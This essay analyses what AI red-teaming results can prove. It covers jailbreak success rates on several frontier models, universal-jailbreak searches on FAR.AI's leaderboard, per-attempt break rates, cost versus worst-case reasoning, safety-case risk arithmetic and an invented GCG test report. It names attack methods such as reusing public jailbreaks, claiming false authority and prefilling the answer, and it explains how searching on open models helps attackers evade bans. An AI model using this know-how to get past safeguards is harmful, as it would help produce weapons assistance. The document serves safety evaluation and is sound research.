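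Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals two surveys both missed. If the searches succeeded independently, the expected number of breakable cases that both missed would be 16 × 22/24, or about 15 of the 58. This is probably too low, because the searches used the same attacker model and are likely to succeed and fail on the same requests. The overlap also can't be used to estimate how many jailbreaks neither search could reach. When Kapoor and colleagues tried the 18 templates on 30 requests to the same model, a judge found at least one harmful answer for every request. That test drew 1,800 answers per request and used a different judge, so some of the successes may be false alarms, but it suggests that jailbreaks exist for many of the 58 cases and the searches missed them.

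## What can a red-team result certify?

A red-team test can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because a search that finds nothing supports only a claim about the attacks the testers tried. How much this limitation matters depends on whether the goal is to make attacks harder or to rule them out.

### What a success proves

If a developer claims that a model never explains how to make a nerve agent, one verified explanation refutes the claim, however many times the model refuses afterward. A weaker claim may still be true. For example, if a tester sends the same prompt 10,000 times and gets one harmful answer, the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt could still be below one in a thousand.

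An attack success rate near 100% leaves almost no room for underestimation. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, describe a May 2026 test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The target was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with downloadable weights. The requests concerned cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every request in its plain form, but three simple attacks got past its safety training:

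| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a public jailbreak | 100% | 15 minutes |
| Inventing a user with special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

Success rates were at least 98% in every domain, so a stronger search could have raised them by at most two percentage points. Testing only the plain requests would have given a rate of zero.

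These rates could still be too high if the judge was lenient, and requests outside the test could produce more dangerous answers. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so a lack of ability probably didn't make its answers harmless.

### What a failed search supports

An accurate report of a failed search states the attack methods, the budget, the attacker's access, the prompt set and the judge, because changing any of them could make the search succeed.

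The choice of method matters because different models are vulnerable to different attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares attacks that try many independent versions of a prompt with attacks that adapt to the target's answers. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4 (71.5% against 45.0%) but less often on GPT-5.1 (26.8% against 50.9%). A tester who used only adaptive attacks on GPT-5.1 because they had worked better on GPT-4 would have made the newer model look much safer than it was.

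Testers and developers may also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are likely in cybersecurity. In its framework for Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic explains that developing an exploit can be part of a legitimate security test, depending on who does it and with what authorization. The same answer could therefore count as a jailbreak under one rule and ordinary professional help under another.

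The report also has to identify the exact system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so a failed attack on it is not evidence that the same attack would fail on Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates fixed jailbreaks from multi-turn ones, so a good result on fixed jailbreaks doesn't hide a bad result on multi-turn ones.

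In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well the models could break into a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The test measured ability, so its results can help estimate what a successful jailbreak would give an attacker, but not how hard it would be to find one.

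### What "held" means on FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared four leading models using the same attacks (*AI Security Leaderboard*). They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encodings, mostly adapted from public sources. They made 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

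The tests used 72 requests in each of five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 others. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72.

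| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Fable 5 and Sol, Timm and colleagues instead estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says these two models "held" but adds that this "is not a certificate of safety."

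The $14,000 comes from a different formula than the $58 and $278. With the formula used for the $14,000, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where Timm and colleagues give both models the same limit of about $14,000 as Fable 5 and Sol. Since the limit is the same wherever they found no universal jailbreak, it mainly reflects the size of their test and can't show which of the models they failed to break is harder to break.

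The random search failed 1,000 times, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks is 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or about 0.3%. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so the search could have missed about 300,000 universal jailbreaks, even if every measurement was correct.

The automated judge also made errors, missing 23.6% of the jailbreaks that humans confirmed in a validation sample. If it missed the same share everywhere, a combination that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fail to qualify. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks for this reason, but they found no sign that these errors affected the ranking of the models.

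A more important limit is that the researchers excluded every attack that adapts to its target, including GCG, because of the cost. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective on the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models that withstood the attacks that were tested.

Other results confirm that "held" is a narrow claim. Franco (2026) ran automated attacks with 7,826 harmful requests against Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that also held in FAR.AI's tests. Three judge models checked every apparent success. Franco concludes that sustained automated attacks can still reliably break even the most thoroughly tested frontier models. This is compatible with FAR.AI's results, because getting a model to comply with some requests over many attempts is much easier than finding one combination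 that works on 75% of the requests in a domain.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an August 2026 article co-written by FAR.AI's chief executive, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also had a universal jailbreak, which made it help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's July result still correctly describes what its 1,500 combinations achieved, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that Sol had no universal jailbreak.

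### Why a rate per attempt is not a worst case

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, this chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones.

An attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one chemical success in 100 would be

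1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 76%.

Real attempts are not independent, because requests differ in difficulty, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better than the formula predicts. The rate per attempt also does not determine the worst case, as two hypothetical models show. In the first model, every prompt has a 1.4% chance of producing harm. In the second, 1.4% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. A randomly chosen prompt has a 1.4% chance of producing harm in either model, but the worst prompt has a 1.4% chance in the first and a 100% chance in the second.

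Gray Swan's public contests suggest that success depends heavily on the attacker. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people (26%) succeeded at least once. Practically everyone would have if they had all made the average number of attempts, each with an independent 2.8% chance of success. Some people may have tried only a few times, but differences in skill probably explain part of the gap. The average rate therefore understates the danger from skilled attackers, who come closest to the worst case.

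### Cost or worst case?

Some people who work on safeguards care more about how much effort an attack takes than about the model's theoretical worst case. They argue mainly that an attacker has to get past a whole service, not just a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes both monitoring and safeguards that block requests. Every failed attempt gives the company a chance to notice the attacker and close the account.

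Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned, and otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

0.01/(0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%.

An attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed if there were no bans. Bans stop five in six attackers, but they don't change the worst behavior that any prompt can elicit from the model.

The cost of finding a jailbreak can also help a buyer choose between models when their worst cases do not. Both Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had universal jailbreaks, so their worst cases may both be close to 1. But FAR.AI's random search found one universal jailbreak for every $58 it spent on Grok 4.5, and it found none on Sol.

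Progress is also easier to see in the cost or time needed to break a model. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports chief executive Matt Fredrikson's account that some open models broke within minutes in the company's first contest, in 2024, while the best-protected models took many hours but usually broke within about a day. He says developers have since made their models much more robust. The worst case might have stayed close to 1 throughout, and if so it would not have shown this improvement.

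But estimates of cost have the same weakness as estimates of the worst case. A successful attack that costs $58 proves that breaking the model costs at most $58, but a failed search can't prove that breaking it costs at least $14,000, because a better method might be cheaper. In FAR.AI's own tests on Grok 4.5, for example, random combinations were universal jailbreaks 6.3% of the time, while the expert's were 77% of the time. If testing each combination cost about the same, someone with the expert's list would spend roughly a twelfth as much per jailbreak.

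A jailbreak can also take almost no effort to use once someone else has developed it, because the next attacker only needs to copy it. The public jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was originally meant for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Struppek and colleagues used it unchanged.

People who put more weight on the worst case cite situations where monitoring and bans don't help. The clearest case is when an attacker has the model's weights, either because the developer published them or because someone stole them. This attacker can search for as long as necessary without anyone noticing. As Struppek and colleagues point out, the developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

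Automated attackers weaken the protection that even a closed model gets from the effort an attack takes. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, the guest discusses jailbreaks that people found on small open models and that then worked on frontier systems, as well as AI attackers trained by reinforcement learning. An attacker who searches on an open model can make all the failed attempts there. If the resulting prompt has a 50% chance of success on the real service, the earlier formula gives 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or about a 91% chance of success before a ban. As AI agents get better at designing attacks, finding such prompts will also take less human skill.

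In the third situation, the output is so dangerous that one success is too many. The average effort needed to elicit it then matters less than the easiest route for the most capable attacker, and developers have reason to worry about prompts that only a very good search would find.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many of an attacker's failed attempts the developer can see. If the risk is nuisance content on a closed service, the developer sees many of them and can tolerate an occasional success, so the effort needed to find a jailbreak is the better measure. If a model has public weights and knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer sees none of the failed attempts, and the worst case matters more.

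### Combining them in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument can use the resources an attack requires if the developer controls access to the system, and the system's worst-case behavior if the developer does not. Timm and colleagues note that a full safety case needs detailed risk modeling and stringent testing, whereas their own standard sets only a minimum.

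Suppose a developer wants to show that the chance of its service contributing to a catastrophe is below 1% a year. It expects 200 serious attackers, each with one account. The chance of success before a ban is 17%, as in the earlier example, and one successful attacker in 10,000 goes on to cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk is about

200 × 0.17 × 0.0001 = 0.3%.

This meets the target only under assumptions that the developer has to defend in the safety case. If each attacker could open ten accounts without the developer connecting them, an attacker's chance of success would rise from 17% to 84%, and the yearly risk would rise to 1.7%. If the weights leaked and every attacker could search until something worked, the yearly risk would be 2%. The developer therefore needs evidence that it can link accounts and protect the weights, or a reason to believe that even an unrestricted attacker would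 gain little.

Different tests supply different parts of this argument. A successful jailbreak sets a minimum for the attacker's chance of success, and tests with known answers indicate how much higher the developer should assume that chance is. Ability tests with the safeguards off, like the UK institute's, help estimate how much a successful attacker would gain. Testers can fine-tune or otherwise tamper with the model to check whether it still has a dangerous ability. A proof may cover one component, such as a filter. None of these tests can replace the others. For example, a low measured success rate gives little assurance if the weights are poorly protected.

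Developers also need to decide which jailbreaks to treat as most urgent. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating system that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026. It rates a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Such ratings could help a safety case distinguish a one-off lapse from a reusable jailbreak that gets a model to help with weapons.

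### A model report

The following report describes an invented test of an invented model:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1 of the model, with its standard system prompt and temperature 1, but without the service's separate filters |
| Prompt set | 200 fixed English requests, each followed by any suffix of up to 30 tokens that a person could type; one message only |
| Access | Full access to the weights |
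| Method and computation | GCG, 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations per run |
| Restarts | 10 runs per request from different random suffixes, or 2.56 million evaluations per request |
| Known-answer pass rate | 31 of 50 planted weaknesses found, or 62% (95% interval: 47% to 75%) |
| Judge | An automated judge flagged answers to 14 requests; two people read them and confirmed harm for 11 |
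| Strongest result | One suffix, chosen from earlier answers, that made the model give usable instructions for a prohibited request |
| Harm estimate from fresh answers | 96 of 300 new answers to that prompt harmful according to the same two people, or 0.32 (95% interval: 0.27 to 0.38) |

The test supports three claims about this system:

- The model does not always refuse these requests.
- The worst case over the prompt set is at least 0.27, with 95% confidence, if the two people judged the answers correctly.
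- At least 11 of the 200 requests have a prompt in the set that can produce a harmful answer.

The search showed that 11 of the 200 requests are vulnerable, but not that the other 189 are safe. It missed 38% of the planted weaknesses, so if natural weaknesses are equally hard to find, about 18 of the 200 requests (11/0.62) are vulnerable. This estimate is rough because natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

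The test also does not show that the worst case is below 0.38, since that limit applies to a single prompt. It does not cover longer suffixes, other languages, conversations or the complete service, whose filters might block the suffix that worked. Comparing the result with another developer's model would require the same requests, budget and judge.

For the 189 requests, the report could accurately conclude: "Ten GCG runs per request, with 256,000 evaluations each and full access to the weights, found no suffix of up to 30 tokens that produced an answer we confirmed as harmful."
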